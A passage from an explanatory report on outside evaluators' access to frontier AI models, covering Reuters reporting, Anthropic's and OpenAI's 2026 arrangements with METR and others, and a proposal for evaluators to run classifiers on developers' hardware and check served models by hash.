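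These commitments are voluntary. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that independent reviews lack agreed standards and legislation. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines standards of appropriate access, but these can be read as anything from prompting alone to full white-box access. Reuters also reported that the companies wanted considerable control over what evaluators publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The same fear could make them reluctant to share weights.

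On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started receiving "employee-like access". Such access may not include the weights, since a company can restrict them even among its own staff.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access OpenAI had promised. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether either company's arrangements let outsiders analyse the weights of its best models.

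Evaluators might be able to give the developer a classifier to run on its own computers and receive only the scores, without holding the weights. If the developer also recorded a hash of the file it tested, evaluators could later check that the developer was serving the same model. They would still have to trust the developer to run the classifier properly, or have someone there to watch.
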